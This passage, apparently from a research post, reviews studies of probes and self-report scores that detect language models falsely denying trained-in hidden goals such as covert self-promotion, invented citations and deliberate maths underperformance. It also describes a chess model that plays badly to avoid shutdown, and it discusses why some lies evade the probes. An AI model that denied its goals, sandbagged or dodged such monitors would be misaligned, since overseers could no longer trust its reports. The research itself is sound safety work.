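| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Gender, male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Gender, female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Maths underperformance | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The first five AUROCs, from 0.904 to 0.997, are very good for introspective falsehoods, given that the training data contained almost none. The probe would be less impressive as an alarm, since it caught 40% of the lies for the median model. That result also used a cutoff set from the model's own honest denials, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which denials were honest.

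The self-report score did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. This weakens the case for using a probe on these models, since a developer could get similar results from the probabilities of two words. However, the probe did much better on the contextual optimism model, and self-report did much better on the two gender models, so using both might catch more lies than either alone.

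Probe size made little difference in this test. The averaged linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe.

### Why some lies were harder to detect

The probe's weak results on the gender models probably don't mean that those models lacked the belief. Besides the self-report score, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It had AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.98 on the two gender models. The oracle reads every layer and token, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the probe, but it shows that the activations contained information the probe missed.

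The results for the maths model are harder to interpret, because it may not have believed that it had the goal until the conversation included an example of it answering a maths question. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 with such an example. The oracle also did worst on this model, with an AUROC of 0.80 without the example.

Some evidence suggests that the model does believe it was trained to underperform. It wrote this in its reasoning for every maths lie in the test, although it might have learned to do so by rote. An oracle AUROC of 0.80, from activations without the reasoning, also suggests that some relevant information was present. Hollinsworth and colleagues think a difference in wording might confuse the probe, because the model tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the gender models write that they "know" the user's gender.

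An example of the behavior raised the AUROC for all eight models, including from 0.91 to 0.99 for invented citations and from 0.81 to 0.93 for the female gender model. False denials therefore seem generally easier to detect after the model has shown the behavior. An auditor could give a model ordinary tasks before asking about its goals, but would have to guess which tasks bring out the behavior.

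### One denial, two kinds of customer

The Bird Labs model provides the best check on whether the probe detects lying or only the subject of the question. Its system prompts for business and free users differ by one line. On questions about GPUs, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to business users and in none of 159 to free users.

In one example, the user asks whether the model is supposed to mention a particular company in its advice, and the model says no. The contrast score is +7.50 if the user is a business customer and −14.34 if the user is on the free tier. The second score is close to the middle of the scores for honest denials. With the 2% cutoff, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

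The free-tier AUROC was still 0.745, whereas a pure lie detector should have scored about 0.5. The free-tier persona may keep some trace of the goal, or questions about promoting companies may raise the contrast score even when the answer is honest. If the questions do have this effect, they could also have inflated the AUROCs for the other models, because each model's lies and honest denials were answers to different questions.

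Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this by comparing two models that both deny having the same goal, although only one has it. The questions match across the two models, and the probe's AUROC was 0.995.

### Censored topics and exam hints

Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied lies that no researcher had trained into a model. They tested six models from Chinese developers on the 90 questions about censored Chinese topics from Casademunt and colleagues. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. The self-report score ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and reached 1.00 on Kimi K3, a much larger model.

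The cutoff also worked on the censored topics, although Hollinsworth and colleagues had not used them to set it. They had chosen a cutoff that flagged 5% of honest transcripts from their own dataset. On the four larger Qwen models, the axial probe caught at least 86% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. The simpler probe of Casademunt and colleagues had flagged a far larger share of honest answers on Qwen3-32B.

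The test was easier than ordinary use would be, because it included only answers that a judge had rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so the probe could have succeeded partly by detecting the topic rather than the deception.

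The axial probe also did well on the exam questions with hints, where a model denies that the hint changed its answer. With a cutoff set on the training data, it caught between 53% and 97% of these lies on all but the two smallest models and flagged at most 7% of honest replies. The averaged linear probes never caught more than 42% without access to the model's reasoning, although they had done almost as well as the axial probe on hidden goals. The more complex axial probe may therefore improve detection of some false statements that models make about themselves but not others.

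### Why the two studies disagree

It would be easy to conclude that more varied training data solved the problem that Cooney and colleagues had found. An appendix by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows that the explanation is less simple. They compare their axial probe with Did-You-Lie on the seven hidden behaviors that both teams tested, and list several differences between the methods:

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe in this comparison |
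|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's own answers about famous cities | 163,016 transcripts, mostly from other models |
| Activations used | One layer, one token | Six layers, every token of the last question and reply |
| What the probe scores | The model's yes or no to an added question | The denial itself, with no added question |
| Honest examples in the test | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of goals that belong to other models |
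| Models in the test | Built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 | Built on Qwen 3.6 only |

To find out how much the type of probe matters, the researchers also trained single-layer linear probes on the new dataset and read their outputs at one token. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges across the four deeper layers they tried.

| Hidden behavior | Did-You-Lie | Single-layer linear probes, new data | Axial probe, new data |
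|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, optimism, citations, self-promotion | about 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gender | about 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Maths underperformance | about 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median over all models | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The total gap in the medians is 0.19. With the best linear layer, moving to the axial probe accounts for about 0.09 of the gap, and everything else, including the new data, accounts for roughly 0.11 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The 0.11 is an upper limit because Hollinsworth and colleagues identified the best layer from the test results. With the worst layer, the linear probe does no better than Did-You-Lie, so the axial probe accounts for the whole gap.

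Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test the effects of the remaining differences separately. They trained probes on smaller parts of their dataset, but only to measure how well the probes monitored AI agents, so we don't know how much the variety or quantity of data helped in the hidden-goal tests. On the maths model, the new data and the axial probe together did slightly worse than Did-You-Lie.

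Unlike the main test, this comparison also leaves the model's reasoning in the transcript. The reasoning usually includes the goal and the plan to deny it, which makes the lies contextual. An axial probe, which can combine information from many tokens, might benefit more from this than a linear probe applied to one token. That could explain why the type of probe matters here but hardly mattered in the main test.

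The test itself may account for some of the improvement, because the self-report score, which uses no training data and no probe, also has a median AUROC of 0.91, far above Did-You-Lie's 0.75. Either asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the two replies is a very effective way to bring out the information, or the lies and honest denials in the second study were easier to tell apart. Running Did-You-Lie on the same transcripts would help show which explanation is right.

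Comparing balanced accuracy in the first study with AUROC in the second also exaggerates the disagreement. A fair comparison uses AUROC for both, and the older probes scored 0.75 on that measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not report how their probes would perform on hidden goals with a cutoff taken from ordinary chat.

All eight models in the two studies learned their goals by imitating a model whose system prompt spelled out the goal, and they learned to write reasoning that states it. Cooney and colleagues warn that such models may still resemble models that are following a prompt. The results may therefore not carry over to goals learned only from rewards. Neither team trained its models to evade a probe.

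### Lies unlike those in training

Other experiments give less reason to expect varied training to produce a general lie detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 honest and dishonest answers in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess program is told it will be shut down if it plays too well, then chooses a bad move and defends it. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie to say whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

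Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more types of lie in the training data didn't help. Training on denials of an ability involving pictures made of text characters did help detect deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that their detectors learned the surface features of each kind of lie.

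Unlike probes, these detectors are fine-tuned models that give a verdict in words, and Hopkins and colleagues did not test hidden goals. Their labels were also less certain, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them. Some of the lies may have been reflexes, or the model may have had no access to the real reason for its answer, in which case training could not teach it to report that reason. The results therefore do not contradict those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, but they show that a large collection of lies is not always enough.

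Natarajan and colleagues instead tried to make Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe more specific. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. Choosing the best-matching probe for each dataset helped more than any single replacement for the original. On test data written for each type, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Using a matching probe helps if an auditor knows what kind of lie to expect. None of their ten main datasets tested denials of a trained-in goal.

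An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why the original probe might miss such denials. The prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company's reputation. When the model truthfully admits that Boeing knew about a software problem, the probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag a true answer as deceptive if the role calls for a lie. By the same logic, the probe would score a denial as honest if the model was trained to deny its goal, because the denial is the answer its role calls for.

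### The missing test of a recall probe

I found no test of a plain recall probe, trained only on true and false statements, on a model that denies a hidden goal.

The closest published tests, all described earlier, are Sturgeon and colleagues' on historical role-play, Kaiser and Enderby's on denials of sentience, and Kumar and colleagues' on beliefs about AI users.

The chat format alone should not prevent such a test from working, because Sturgeon and colleagues' probe still ranked known facts well in that format at a suitable layer. However, its scores shifted up or down overall, so the cutoff would need adjusting.

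Aliasing is the more serious worry. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe trained only where a model answers truthfully may track the prescribed answer instead of the truth. For a model trained to deny its goal, the denial is the prescribed answer, so such a probe would give the lie a high truth score, while a probe that tracked the model's beliefs would give it a low one.

The Bird Labs model would be a good way to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could train a recall probe on the original Qwen model, freeze it, and score "I promote Bird Labs" and "I do not promote Bird Labs" as the Bird Labs model's replies to business customers and to free users, changing only the line about the customer. The denial should score lower with business customers if the probe tracks what the model believes about itself, and high with both groups if it tracks the prescribed answer.
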